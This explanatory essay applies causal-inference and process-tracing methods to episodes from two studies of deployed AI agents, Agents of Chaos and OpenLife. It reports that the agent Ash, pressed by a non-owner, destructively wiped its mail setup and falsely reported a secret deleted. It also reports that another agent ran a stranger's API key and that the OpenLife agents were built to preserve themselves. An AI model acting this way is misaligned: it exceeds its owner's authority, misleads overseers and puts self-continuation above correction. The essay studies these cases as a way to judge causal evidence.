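# Case studies of AI agents in open deployments: linking an agent's behaviour to a specific intervention

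## How a deployed agent works and what it means to cause its response

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that plans and takes actions over many steps, such as sending email, running commands or posting on websites. Some agents now run for weeks on the open internet or in shared workspaces. In an open deployment, an agent runs where people, services and other agents can affect it, and the researcher does not control what happens. Researchers who watch such deployments report episodes in which a strange email arrives or someone edits the agent's instructions, and the agent later does something it had not done before. It is hard to tell whether the earlier event caused the later behaviour.

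### The parts of an OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw is an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools, a schedule and messaging channels. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) used it to run six agents for two weeks while twenty AI researchers talked to them and tried to make them fail. Each agent had its own virtual machine, where it could run commands and change files. The agents had email accounts and talked to people and to each other on Discord. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) built on the same framework and gave six agents the task of sustaining themselves on the open internet.

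The agent's model keeps nothing from one session to the next. Each time the model runs, OpenClaw assembles the text it works from, called the context. Continuity comes from plain text files in a folder on the agent's machine. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md the agent's persona and limits, IDENTITY.md its name and self-description, and MEMORY.md the facts and decisions it has kept for the long term. There is also a dated note for each day. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions. From here on, "memory files" means any text that an agent writes and OpenClaw later feeds back to it.

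According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model retains only what is saved to disk and has no hidden state. This makes causes easier to trace, because an earlier event can affect the agent's later behaviour only through text that an investigator could in principle read. That text may be a memory file, the history of a conversation that is still open, or an old note that the agent found with its search tool. The agent's behaviour can also change because its supplier has changed the model.

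An investigator who finds a suggestive sentence in a file on disk still has to check that it reached the model. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* restricts MEMORY.md to the agent's main private session, so a line in that file cannot by itself explain what the agent did in a group channel. By default, OpenClaw also cuts long files at 20,000 characters before adding them to the context. The investigator can check what the model received in the trajectory, the recorded sequence of what the agent read, produced and did.

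A heartbeat is a scheduled signal that wakes the agent, every 30 minutes by default, so that it can act without anyone messaging it. In the version that Shapira and colleagues used, each heartbeat prompted the agent to work through a checklist in a file named HEARTBEAT.md, which could include checking its email. They had expected agents to use heartbeats to pursue their own projects, but the agents rarely did. People started most of the actions in the study, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. Bau Lab, the laboratory behind the study, describes more initiative in *OpenClaw AI Agents*, where agents re-authenticated a crashed email connection at 3 a.m. without being asked. Both accounts can be true of different occasions, but the paper's is more careful, and it is a reason to look for a human prompt before crediting an agent with initiative.

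### One email's path through the system

Ash was one of the six agents, and its owner was a researcher named Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, who had no authority over Ash, asked it to keep a made-up password secret, and Ash agreed. Ash then revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, and Natalie asked it to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. Natalie kept pressing, and Ash eventually offered to reset the whole mail account, which it described as a "nuclear" option. She approved, then confirmed when Ash checked again, and Ash wiped its local mail setup. The email stayed on the provider's server, where Chris could still see it.

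While a conversation like this stays open, the whole exchange remains in the context and can affect every reply. It leaves the context when the session closes, or when the conversation grows so long that OpenClaw replaces it with a summary. Just before summarising, OpenClaw runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save anything important. After the exchange leaves the context, the email influences the agent mainly through what the agent wrote about it, which may be wrong. For example, Ash falsely reported that the secret had been deleted, and a note saying so would have carried the error into later sessions.

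A daily note influences the agent only briefly unless something renews it. In current versions of OpenClaw, today's and yesterday's notes load when a new session starts, and older ones load only if the agent searches for them. A scheduled background process promotes selected items into MEMORY.md, where they can last indefinitely. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describes a label on every entry that gives its origin as the owner, the agent, an untrusted outside source, or the system's own scaffolding. Untrusted entries cannot be promoted. The labels are an incomplete record for tracing an email's influence, because text that the agent derives from a tool's output takes the class of whoever sent the message that opened the turn. If Chris types "check your mail" and Ash summarises a stranger's message, the summary is labelled with Chris's class rather than the stranger's.

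The email may also lead the agent to change its instructions. If Ash had added a line to AGENTS.md telling itself never to discuss other people's emails, OpenClaw would include that line in the model's input in every later session, and the line need not mention Natalie. OpenClaw recommends keeping the folder under git, a program that stores dated versions of files. An investigator can use those versions to place an edit between two events, and can do so more precisely if someone saves versions often.

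An intervention's effects can also persist outside the agent's own files. The day after the reset, Chris asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it, and Ash published a long account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A day later, acquaintances told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing credentials. By then, Natalie's request had contributed to the behaviour of an agent she had never written to. Erasing Ash's memory files would not have undone that, and Ash could have come across its own story again on Moltbook with no record of its origin.

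### Who disturbed the agent, and when

A perturbation is a datable event that changes an agent's situation. An intervention is a perturbation that someone makes on purpose, such as Natalie's request. An outage is usually a perturbation but not an intervention. An episode is one perturbation and the response attributed to it. The perturbations in Shapira and colleagues' deployment came from four kinds of source, some of which left much better records than others.

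| Source | Example | Is the time known? | Is the content known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Invented bank details planted in an agent's mailbox | Yes | Yes, word for word |
| Operator (whoever runs the agent) | Upgrade of OpenClaw on 10 February 2026 | Yes, to the day | In part, since a new version changes many things at once |
| Stranger | Another agent's "arrests" list naming Ash | Only when the researchers heard of it | From a saved image, since the post has gone |
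| Accident | Scheduled tasks that failed to run | Roughly | Often only after someone finds the fault |

Investigators need to know when a perturbation occurred to show that it came before the response. They also need a record of its content to present the same perturbation to a second agent or to a restarted copy of the first.

The source of an intervention also matters because it affects whether the timing depends on the agent's behaviour. A researcher can set the time in advance or choose it at random, so that it is unrelated to what the agent is doing. Operators seldom do this. They change a setting because the agent has been misbehaving, and an agent at its worst will often improve somewhat even without the change. Strangers also react to what they see. For example, Natalie asked for the deletion because Ash had already let slip that there was a secret.

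Identifying the cause of a response is harder when the agent, or someone dealing with it, follows a sustained strategy, meaning a course of action kept up for days or weeks. Suppose a stranger writes to an agent every day for three weeks, friendly at first and then demanding, and in the third week the agent hands over a file. There is no single date on which to compare before with after. Each message was a reply to the agent's last one, so the agent partly shaped the treatment whose effect is in question. Over three weeks the operator may also have changed the software, and the agent will have rewritten its memory files many times. It is also unclear what to compare the strategy with. The stranger might never have written, might have given up after a week, or might have written just as often but stayed polite, and the strategy's effect could be different relative to each of these.

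### What "cause" means here

Saying that a perturbation caused a response means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the perturbation and with all else the same. If Y₁ is the outcome with the perturbation and Y₀ is the outcome without it, the causal effect is Y₁ − Y₀. For Ash, the outcome is 1 if it wipes its mail setup and 0 if it does not. Natalie asked for the deletion and Ash wiped the setup, so Y₁ is 1. If Ash would have left its mail alone without the request, Y₀ is 0 and the effect is 1.

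Nobody can observe Y₀, because Ash went through that day only once, with the request in it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. More detailed logging does not remove it, since a log records only what happened. Researchers can use a stand-in for Y₀, such as the same agent in an earlier week, a similar agent that had no such email, or a copy restarted from a saved state. Using any of these means assuming that it resembles the true counterfactual closely enough.

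The definition also allows one response to have several causes. If Ash had had a tool for deleting single emails, it would probably have used it, so the missing tool also made a difference. Similarly, the Moltbook post depended on both the secret and Chris's instruction to write about the day. When people disagree about which of these was "the" cause, they are usually comparing what happened with different alternatives.

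Ash's case also shows how the cause of a single action differs from a general tendency. Natalie's request very probably caused the wipe, since Ash proposed the step, asked for confirmation and acted when she gave it. That does not mean agents asked to delete an email tend to destroy their mail setups. Most might decline, or tell the sender to change her password. Conversely, a kind of message that reliably unsettles agents may have played no part in a particular agent's action.

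Chance makes it harder to tell whether an email caused a particular response. A language model can produce different outputs from the same starting text, even at fixed settings, so a response that follows an email might also have occurred without it. In an invented example, a researcher restarts an agent many times from one saved state. With a certain stranger's email in the inbox, the agent stops answering unknown senders in 60 per cent of runs. Without the email, it stops in 20 per cent, so the email's general effect is 40 percentage points. Now suppose the live agent received the email and stopped answering. Even with data from all these runs, the researcher can only give a range for the probability that the email made the difference. That probability is between two-thirds and 1, because at most 20 of every 60 stops that follow the email would have happened anyway.

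One run with the email and one without provide far weaker evidence. If the email had no effect and the agent fell silent in 40 per cent of runs regardless, about a quarter of such pairs would still show silence in the run with the email and not in the other (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24). An open deployment normally provides only one of the two runs.

A confounder is something else that could have produced both the apparent cause and the response, or that changed at the same time as the apparent cause. For example, a mail outage could provoke impatient messages from people and erratic behaviour from the agent, making it seem that the messages had upset the agent. The upgrade of 10 February could be a confounder of the second kind, because it repaired part of the scheduling trouble. If an owner scolded an agent that day for ignoring its inbox and saw it check promptly on the 11th, the owner could not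 tell from the dates alone whether the scolding or the upgrade was responsible. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge a confounder of this kind in their own deployment, where they rewrote the agents' system prompt and made several other changes.

Internal validity is how well a study supports the claim that a particular perturbation caused the response in the case studied. The main threats to it are confounders and chance. External validity is how far the finding holds for other agents, models, settings or times. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that an agent's behaviour depends on its memory, tools and surroundings as well as on its model. A laboratory test with hundreds of restarts can therefore have excellent internal validity and still mislead about live agents.

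Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen, and one good example is enough for that. They say explicitly that they did not set out to estimate how often failures occur. It is less clear how far the Ash episode generalizes. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, while two of the other agents in the study ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and it lacked an ordinary tool that a better-equipped agent would have. The framework has also changed. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, an operator who wants regular inbox checks now has to schedule them as separate jobs, so the same email sent to a default installation today could sit unread until somebody asked about it.

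## OpenLife: episodes from six agents on the open internet

Masumori and colleagues studied whether agents could keep themselves running and gave them no other task, whereas *Agents of Chaos* reports attempts to make agents fail. From about twelve weeks of records, the team selected a handful of episodes that each link a perturbation or a sustained strategy to something the agents did later. They describe the work as a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. The case for a causal link is strong in some episodes and weak in others, so they are worth examining one at a time.

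### The deployment and its records

The first agent, sami, started on 27 March 2026, and five more (liv, nyx, uro, me and ne) joined later. The six agents used models from four families: sami and uro used Claude Sonnet 4.6, ne and liv used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent called me used GPT-5.4, and nyx used Gemma 4, which the researchers ran locally. A seventh agent, kei, changed code and settings under human oversight and did not have to keep itself alive.

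Each agent started with a budget of $600 and paid for every call it made to a model. The researchers counted an agent as dead if it ran out of money. No agent earned enough to keep going on its own, so from 9 May the researchers paid them a basic income of $15 a day.

The researchers kept session logs, memory files, Discord conversations, budget logs and dated file versions in git. These contain about 10,500 Discord messages and 70,000 model turns. Such records could be used to date many events to the minute, but most of the published episodes are short narratives without dates or extracts.

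One agent, sami, also left a public record. Under the bylines sami openlife and samiopenlife, it wrote about its own life on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers, and later on a separate blog. These posts date events that the researchers leave undated and mention some that the researchers omit. But a language model wrote them to attract paying readers, and their numbers do not always agree. On day 58, in *What $15 a Day Buys You*, samiopenlife put the agent's running costs so far at $870. On day 79, in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, it put them at $2,370. Three weeks at $30 a day, the higher of the two allowances it mentioned, would have added only $630. The agent had apparently multiplied the number of days by its daily allowance at the time of each post.

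### The five-minute heartbeat and the new name

At first, a heartbeat signal woke sami every five minutes. Each time, the agent read its notes, found nothing to do, wrote that it was going back to sleep, and stopped. It counted more than 40 such wakings, which used $0.85 of its $1 daily budget (sami openlife, 2026, *$600 to Live*). The researchers similarly describe dozens of overnight wakings at a few cents each.

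After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent chose the name sami and rewrote SOUL.md, the file that holds its persona, around a greeting to the next self to wake up. Masumori and colleagues take this as evidence that "a crisis in persistence conditions can reorganize self-description", not as proof of a stable identity.

The agent's own account, dated 29 March, records many more events that day. In the morning its creator changed the heartbeat to 24 hours and told it to set its own alarms. In the afternoon he told it that it had $600 for thirty days and would then have to earn its living or die. While they were setting up accounts, he pointed out that "openlife" was the name of the framework and asked whether it wanted a name of its own. It chose sami, from a Japanese word for waking. SOUL.md still described "an excellent assistant", and the agent replaced that text with its own.

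A simple explanation for the new name, which the paper omits, is therefore that someone suggested it. The name's meaning fits the sleepless nights, but an agent that begins every session without memory has reason to think about waking whatever its heartbeat interval.

The rewrite of SOUL.md is harder to explain. The crisis may explain it, because the greeting addresses a reader who wakes up knowing nothing, and the agent had just woken that way dozens of times. In *Week 1*, sami openlife (2026) also reported remarking on day 2 that a slightly different version of itself read the same files at each waking. If the date is right, the theme came before the relief, the talk of death and the question about the name. However, the agent published that summary only at the end of the week, when it already had a story about what had happened, so the date may be unreliable.

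Relief could also have produced the rewrite. An agent that spends 85 per cent of its money on going back to sleep has little left for writing about itself. The longer interval freed that money, and the daily allowance seems to have risen from $1 at the same time, since later on 29 March sami (2026) reported $16.70 still available for the day. If time and money were what mattered, an agent that had never had the five-minute heartbeat might have rewritten its file too. The crisis would still be an indirect cause, since it presumably led the researchers to lengthen the interval, but that differs from the claim that the crisis directly reorganized how the agent described itself.

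The agent had also been reading reports by Qualia Machine, another AI system run by its creator. Qualia Machine lost its memory between sessions too, and had written at length about identity. In *$600 to Live*, sami openlife listed these reports among the things that had moved it in its first three days, just before the name and the new SOUL.md. A model that reads essays about reconstructing a self from files may well write a similar one.

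The rewrite on 29 March might also have been routine maintenance by a built-in process. Masumori and colleagues describe a background process called "insight", which looks for patterns in memory and proposes edits to SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md. They do not say when they added it, but they say they added processes while the agents ran. The *Week 1* summary dates the first sensor process to day 4 and the first memory process to day 5, both after the rewrite. Because "insight" works from patterns in memory, it probably was not added before either of them, so it is unlikely to explain the rewrite.

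A simpler feature, the editable SOUL.md that comes with OpenClaw, did exist on day 3. It made the rewrite possible and gave an assistant's description to an agent that had just been told to fend for itself, but it doesn't explain the timing. OpenClaw's default prompt also called the agent a personal assistant and told it not to pursue self-preservation. Removing this text can't have prompted the rewrite, because the removal came later, whether it happened in late April, as the researchers say, or on day 5, as sami said.

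The agent probably took the theme of the new text from its wakings, and probably wrote it when it did because of the changes of 29 March. The published evidence does not show that the agent would have kept its old description if the heartbeat had been set to 24 hours from the start.

### Ignored posts, closed accounts and an unsolicited key

Masumori and colleagues next describe agents that learned to distrust their surroundings. The agents' mass posting drew little response, and someone dismissed it as "slop". Platforms blocked their attempts to earn money, and logins failed while budgets fell. The agents then moved towards writing that only they could produce, platforms that suited them better, and relationships instead of broadcasting.

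The change in the agent's writing is the best documented part of this. In *35 Views, 0 Dollars, 12 Articles*, sami openlife reports that the agent had published 17 articles by day 4, which had drawn 35 views and one reaction. Two personal stories had ten views each, while its technical articles had two at most. The agent concluded that people read stories, and announced that it would publish fewer, better articles from day 5. According to sami openlife's *Day 6*, it was still writing news summaries on day 6, when someone told it to stop and write about itself. The essay it wrote next had 59 views within the day.

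The agent had noticed the pattern before anyone pointed it out, but it did not act on it consistently until a person told it to. It also did not slow down much: it had written 41 articles by day 9, about five a day since the announcement. The poor numbers and the advice both gave the agent reason to shift towards personal writing, and it is impossible to tell from this record how much either would have changed its writing alone.

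The agent's move to other platforms may not have involved much learning. DEV Community banned its account after about thirty days, and Zenn, a Japanese site for programmers, suspended it too. Its bids on a marketplace for agents all failed. Once the two sites had shut it out, the agent had to publish elsewhere, whatever it had concluded about them. Because the perturbation directly removed the old behaviour, the link between them is strong, but the case provides little evidence of how the agent adapts.

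The agent liv received an unsolicited email containing an API key, a password that lets a program use an online service. It ran a command with the key before checking whether the sender was legitimate, though nothing serious came of it. Masumori and colleagues write that the agents "in response" began to record a level of trust for each contact and to check outcomes instead of relying on claims.

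The paper doesn't date the email or the first rating, and it quotes no entry that mentions the email. It also attributes the response to "the agents", although only liv made the mistake, so the lesson must somehow have passed from liv to the others. The researchers were extending the memory system during the same weeks, and someone may have proposed a trust field as part of that work.

The habit of checking outcomes has another plausible source. *I Die Every 30 Minutes*, by sami openlife, reports that by day 6 the agent had failed 52 times to set a working alarm, partly because one command's default setting made alarms silently fail to fire. An agent could learn from such failures to check results, without any stranger trying to deceive it. The git history should show when the first trust rating appeared and what the agent wrote beside it. The published account would be much more convincing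 if that note mentioned the email.

### A comment that became a game

On day 7 a reader commented on one of sami's essays and asked the agent to build an online game that it could embed in a post. The agent built 30 Minutes, a browser game in which the player has 30 seconds to live, a $600 budget and an alarm to set before time runs out.

This is the best-supported link in the paper. *I Built a Game About My Life in 3 Minutes*, by sami openlife, quotes the reader's request, and the agent named that request as the reason for the game. A game is an unusual thing for this agent to make, and it appeared within hours of the request. A second post by sami openlife, *A Human Asked Me to Build a Game About My Life*, gives the time as 25 minutes instead of three, but the shorter figure covers only the time a sub-agent took to write the code.

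The agent made a game because the reader asked for one, but the reader hadn't asked for it to be about the agent's life. That subject came from the agent's situation and the essay the reader was commenting on.

Masumori and colleagues also count the game, along with liv's API key, as a warning that outside text can steer an agent, and say that such warnings led to the trust ratings. But neither of sami's posts about the game describes it as a warning. The agent was pleased with the game and told readers to copy and change it. The stranger's comment very probably led to the game, but there is little sign that the game made the agents wary of strangers.

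### A warning shared between agents

One agent exposed a fraudulent marketplace for odd jobs and warned the others, which the researchers say saved each of them from having to learn the lesson separately. No other agent fell for the scam, but it is difficult to attribute that to the warning. The others might never have come across the marketplace, or might have recognised the fraud themselves, particularly if they shared a model with the agent that exposed it. The paper has no case of an agent meeting the marketplace, looking up the note and turning away, which is the evidence one would want before crediting the warning.

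Masumori and colleagues describe institutions that the agents built around trust. Agents could prove that they were continuing, autonomous individuals in three ways: by passing an authentication gateway without human help, by showing a continuous record of running on their own budget, and by collecting signatures from established agents. The agents also designed a procedure that let an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere only after the group agreed that the agent's host machine had died.

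The researchers present this as the community adopting together what individuals had learned from defending themselves, but at least one part, the gateway, may have a different origin. On day 6, sami agreed to work for Their Inc., a company that builds infrastructure for AI to take part in society and is one of Masumori's affiliations. The same day, sami designed AI Verify, a test that visitors pass to prove that they are AI, which closely resembles the gateway. Working for such a company would give sami a reason to work on identity even if no one had tried to cheat it.

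### Eleven weeks of essays and a five-dollar sale

Around day 79, the agent compiled twenty of its essays into a short book. A stranger bought it for $5 on day 85, by the researchers' count. Masumori and colleagues write that the agents' adaptation "eventually paid off" with this sale, and call it the first income an OpenLife agent earned on its own, outside any task they had assigned.

The book could not have existed without the essays, but one sale barely supports the claim that the change of strategy worked. A shorter collection at the same price had earned nothing by day 79. On day 99, after 170 essays, the book was still the agent's only sale, as sami acknowledged in *170 essays 1 sale*. A single purchase could easily have depended on one reader's taste, and we can't know what the buyer would have done if the agent had kept writing news summaries.

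As evidence that the writing itself had persuaded the buyer, samiopenlife claimed in *What Buying Looked Like* that he had read 88 essays in order before paying. The agent did not explain how it knew this, and said it had been unaware of him at the time. On day 84, it also put the number of essays on that blog at 79, in *What I'm Selling and Why It Costs Five Dollars*.

The dates disagree as well. The agent dated the sale to 14 June, day 80 from its start, though a five-day error in the running count would reconcile the two accounts. "First income" also needs qualifying, since the agent reported earning $50 in its second week for building a bot for a client. The researchers do not mention this payment, possibly because they had arranged the job.

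*What It's Like When the Third One Sells* (samiopenlife, 2026) reports that the same person bought the second and third volumes in July and August, which is slight evidence that they liked the writing and did not buy by accident. By 13 August, eleven copies had sold. *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells* attributes these to eleven people, although samiopenlife's own earlier post said one person had bought three. It also says that Masumori set up the files, payment and storefront for the fourth volume, which the agent could not do itself.

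### Studying a system while changing it

Masumori and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They kept changing the architecture by adding processes, sensors and tools, often at the agents' request. People created accounts, repaired failures and carried out changes. The researchers also acknowledge that the rewritten prompt was a confounder.

Posts by sami show that such help partly explains its persistence after GitHub, a site for sharing code, banned it on day 7. One collaborator set up a replacement server within hours, and another gave it a machine of its own. The researchers say they left day-to-day behaviour undirected, but on day 6 someone the agent did not identify told it that it was too complacent about money, and it then started looking for paid coding work. The paper lists a Sonnet model as the underlying model, but this may have changed, since on day 4 the agent was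 calculating the cost of its sessions at Claude Opus rates.

The agents could also learn how the project described them. The researchers kept the description "open-world artificial life" out of the prompts but did not hide it, and they accept that this may have primed some of the self-reflection. The exposure came early for sami. On day 3, the day of the rewrite, it chose as its birthday what it said was the date of the first International Conference on Artificial Life. By day 4 it was naming Masumori in its published writing, and its website described its situation as an experiment. An agent that knew people were studying it as a form of life might well write a greeting to its next self.

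OpenLife defends openness to revision and human help as part of its method. The researchers build a system that tries to persist, see what difficulties it meets, and then build what it turns out to need. The paper argues that self-maintenance and niche construction (an organism's reshaping of its own surroundings) can be studied "only in a system allowed to change, not one frozen for measurement".

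This is right about the agents' own changes. An agent that builds a sensor or starts a trust file is doing what the researchers want to observe, and forbidding it would leave them with nothing to study. But changes the researchers make are interventions, and they can let agents alter their surroundings without changing the prompt, the budget and the memory system themselves in the same few weeks. The two kinds of change are harder to separate when an agent asks for a change and a person makes it, but a published log of who asked for what, and when, would still have removed much of the doubt.

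In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for artificial-life research. They argue that a good testbed lets researchers tell real results from artefacts, so a result should survive changes to incidental details of the implementation. They also want different laboratories to be able to compare runs. OpenLife has had one run, and details of its implementation changed along the way. Najarro and colleagues do not require a fixed system, and they recommend disturbing it deliberately to find out which conditions drive a behaviour.

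The defence works better for the paper's main contribution than for the episodes. One example is enough to show that people can build and observe an agent that has to cover its own costs. But saying that agents adopted trust ratings in response to an email implies a claim about what they would have done without it, and that claim needs as much evidence in an exploratory study as in any other.

### How the episodes were chosen

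Masumori and colleagues say they drew "a handful of episodes" from the deployment, but they give no rule for choosing them. In each one, a disturbance or strategy seemed to lead to a response, so the episodes were selected for the link they are supposed to show.

Coincidence alone would produce plenty of such episodes. Suppose that each of six agents meets one notable disturbance and does one striking thing every week for twelve weeks, and that the two are unrelated. A striking act would follow about one in seven of the 72 disturbances within 24 hours. That is about ten pairs, more than the paper reports, and a reader who saw only those ten would find them persuasive.

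Selecting case studies also hides disturbances that changed nothing. For example, the 52 failed alarms are not among the paper's case studies, though they suggest an agent that is slow to learn from trouble. Its instructions already described setting an alarm as a matter of life and death, but it still failed dozens of times before it wrote itself a rule for setting alarms. It noted that it had learned the rule on day 6 "after 52 alarm failures", which ties the response to its cause more directly than anything published about the trust ratings.

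Some disturbances are outside events rather than interventions by the researchers. In the agent's second week, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped customers from using their Claude Code subscriptions inside tools such as OpenClaw, as sami openlife described in *The Company That Made My Brain Wants to Shut Down My Home*. A fairer sample of episodes would include every disturbance of one kind, such as every account ban, and report what each agent did next, even if it did nothing.

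The table rates the published episodes on the evidence in the paper and in sami's posts.

| Episode | How precisely is the cause dated? | How directly does the response refer to it? | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute heartbeat, then a new name and self-description | To the day; the relief came on 29 March, the same day as the response | The greeting addresses a self that has just woken, but does not mention the heartbeat | The creator's suggestion of a name, for the name; more time and money, for the rewrite |
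| Ignored posts, then more personal writing | To the day, from the view counts of day 4 | Directly; the agent cited the counts when it announced the change | A person's advice on day 6 |
| Closed accounts, then a move to other platforms | Roughly, within the first 40 days | Directly; the agent listed the closures | None for the move itself, but it may have been forced and not learned |
| Unsolicited API key, then trust ratings | No published date | No published entry mentions the email | Changes to the memory system, or lessons from the agent's own failing tools |
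| Reader's comment, then a game | To the day, with the wording | Directly; the agent quoted the request | None for the game; the subject came from the agent's own situation |
| Scam warning, then no repeat by other agents | No published date | No published case of an agent heeding the warning | The other agents never met the scam, or would have spotted it themselves |
| Essay writing, then a book sale | No single date; the writing went on for about eleven weeks | The book consists of the essays, but the buyer's reasons come only from the agent | One reader's taste, whatever the agent's change of strategy |

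## Testing a causal account of a single episode

Process tracing is a method for comparing rival explanations of something that happened once. Political scientists use it for events they cannot rerun, such as a tax reform or a decision not to use nuclear weapons. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. Evidence is diagnostic if it is more likely to exist under one explanation than under another.

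The investigator writes the causal account as a chain of steps and lists the trace that each step should have left. She does the same for each rival account, and only then searches the records. In the OpenLife heartbeat episode, for example, sami rewrote SOUL.md on the day its five-minute heartbeat ended. According to the waking account, the repeated wakings led to the rewrite, and without them the agent would have kept its old text that day. According to the conversation account, the creator's remarks that day about money, death and a name led to the rewrite, and the agent would have rewritten the file whatever its heartbeat had been.

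| Step in the waking account | Trace it should have left | Likely under the conversation account too? |
|---|---|---|
| The heartbeat wakes the agent dozens of times | Sessions five minutes apart in the log, and their cost in the budget log | Yes, since the wakings happened either way |
| The agent notices that it rebuilds itself from notes each time | A remark written before the interval changed | Quite likely |
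| The agent has the wakings in view when it edits SOUL.md | Text about them in the context of that session | Quite likely |
| The wakings lead it to make the edit | A statement of that reason just before the edit | Unlikely |

If the conversation account is true, the creator's messages should be in the context of the session that made the edit. The agent should also say something about no longer being an assistant, and the new text should include the name or the $600.

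Collier stresses that process tracing fails if the investigator cannot describe each step well. In this case, the investigator would need the full text of SOUL.md before and after the edit, the time of the edit, and the heartbeat interval in use. Masumori and colleagues quote the new greeting, "To the next self who wakes up: good morning", but not the rest of the file.

### Four tests for a trace

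Collier describes four tests, adapted from the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Stephen Van Evera. The tests differ in how probable a trace is if the account is true and how probable it is if the rival is true. The numbers below are illustrative. The last two columns show how much the result multiplies the odds on the account. Odds of 3 to 1 mean that the account is three times as probable as its rival.

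| Test | Probability of the trace if the account is true | Probability if the rival is true | Odds multiply by, if found | Odds multiply by, if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 0.05 |

Straw-in-the-wind evidence only slightly changes the odds that a causal account is correct, whether it is present or absent. An example is a gloomy tone in the agent's notes after a bad night.

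A hoop test is most informative when the account fails it. If the account is that an email changed an agent's behaviour through a line in MEMORY.md, the model must have received that line. The account is nearly ruled out if the line was not in the context. Finding it there adds little support, because the line may have had no effect on what the model did.

A smoking gun is evidence that strongly supports a causal account if found but counts only slightly against it if missing. For the waking account, one example would be a message sami wrote just before the edit, saying that it was changing the file because of the night's wakings. Agents often edit files without giving a reason, so the absence of such a message would be only weak evidence against the account.

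A doubly decisive trace, which is rare, shows whether an account is true or false. Suppose the account is that an agent pasted an instruction from a stranger's email into AGENTS.md, and the email contained three odd misspellings. If the account is true, the same misspellings should appear in the file. They would almost never appear there otherwise.

Collier calls these categories a useful heuristic that researchers should not apply rigidly. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would drop them, because evidence differs only in degree. They point out that Bennett illustrated a smoking gun with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, which multiply the odds by only four. They suggest reserving "decisive" for evidence that multiplies the odds by about 1,000, which is far more than even the doubly decisive trace in the table does.

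### The heartbeat episode in numbers

Bayes' rule states how evidence should change the odds. With W for the waking account, C for the conversation account and E for the evidence, it is:

P(W | E) / P(C | E) = [P(W) / P(C)] × [P(E | W) / P(E | C)]

The left side is the posterior odds, meaning the odds after seeing the evidence. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each account.

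Fairfield and Charman insist on comparing an account with specific rival accounts, rather than simply with the possibility that it is false. In their example, investigators find a murder suspect's glove at the scene. This is quite likely if a vengeful ex-spouse committed the murder and framed the suspect, but unlikely if a stranger did it. The probability of finding the glove "if he is innocent" therefore has no clear value. To estimate a likelihood, the investigator supposes one account is true and asks how surprising the trace would be.

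The numbers below are assumed for illustration. Fairfield and Charman suggest equal priors when there is no good reason to favour one hypothesis, so the two accounts start at even odds. The probabilities for each trace are conditional on the earlier traces.

Masumori and colleagues report that, according to the logs, sami realised that a self without memory was reconstructing "me" from its predecessor's diary at each waking. Such a remark is very likely under the waking account (0.9) and fairly likely under the conversation account (0.6), since the agent woke just as often. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5 in favour of the waking account.

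The new greeting addresses a self that has just woken. Suppose the probability of such a greeting is 0.6 if the wakings prompted the rewrite and 0.2 if the conversation did. This gives a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the wakings.

The timing favours the conversation account. The agent made the edit on the day its creator talked to it about money and a name. The estimated probability of that timing is 0.9 if the conversation prompted the edit and 0.3 if the wakings did, because the wakings could also have prompted it on either of the previous two days or later in the week. The likelihood ratio of the wakings account to the conversation account is therefore one-third.

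Multiplying gives 1 × 1.5 × 3 × ⅓ = 1.5, or odds of 3 to 2 for the waking account, which is a probability of 60 per cent.

A sceptic could reasonably object to the ratio for the greeting, because the wakings happened under both accounts and the agent had the theme available whatever made it open the file. If the greeting's probability under the conversation account is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the ratio halves to 1.5, the posterior odds fall to 0.75, and the waking account's probability falls to 43 per cent. Changing one debatable estimate therefore changes which account is more probable. Fairfield and Charman warn that this tends to happen when pieces of evidence favour different accounts.

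The result also depends on which accounts the investigator considers. Sami had been reading another AI system's essays about identity, and these might have prompted the rewrite. Suppose this third account has the same prior probability as the others and gives probabilities of 0.6 for the greeting (the same as the waking account), 0.6 for the remark and 0.3 for the timing. The probability of the waking account then falls from 60 to 43 per cent, although the evidence hasn't changed.

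Alternatively, the rewrite may have needed both the wakings and the conversation. Fairfield and Charman's calculation requires accounts that exclude one another, so the investigator has to add this as a separate account and limit each of the original two to a single cause. The combined account fits all three traces well, giving them probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. If all three accounts start out equally probable, the probability that the wakings made a difference, alone or together with the conversation, is 86 per cent. Starting with a lower probability for the combined account would give a lower figure.

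These traces are too weak to settle the question, but the calculation helps identify what evidence would. Suppose the session log has a 0.5 chance of containing a statement linking the wakings to the edit if the original waking account is true, and a 0.05 chance if the conversation account is. Finding the statement would raise the probability of the waking account from 60 to 94 per cent, and not finding it would lower the probability to 44 per cent. Masumori and colleagues kept the session logs, so they could check for such a statement.

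### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation goes wrong if the investigator treats traces as independent when they are not. Suppose sami wrote its remark about waking in a diary file and later published five posts that retold it. Each post would seem to deserve the same ratio as the diary entry, 1.5. Counting all six gives 1.5⁶, or about 11, and puts the probability of the waking account at 92 per cent instead of 60.

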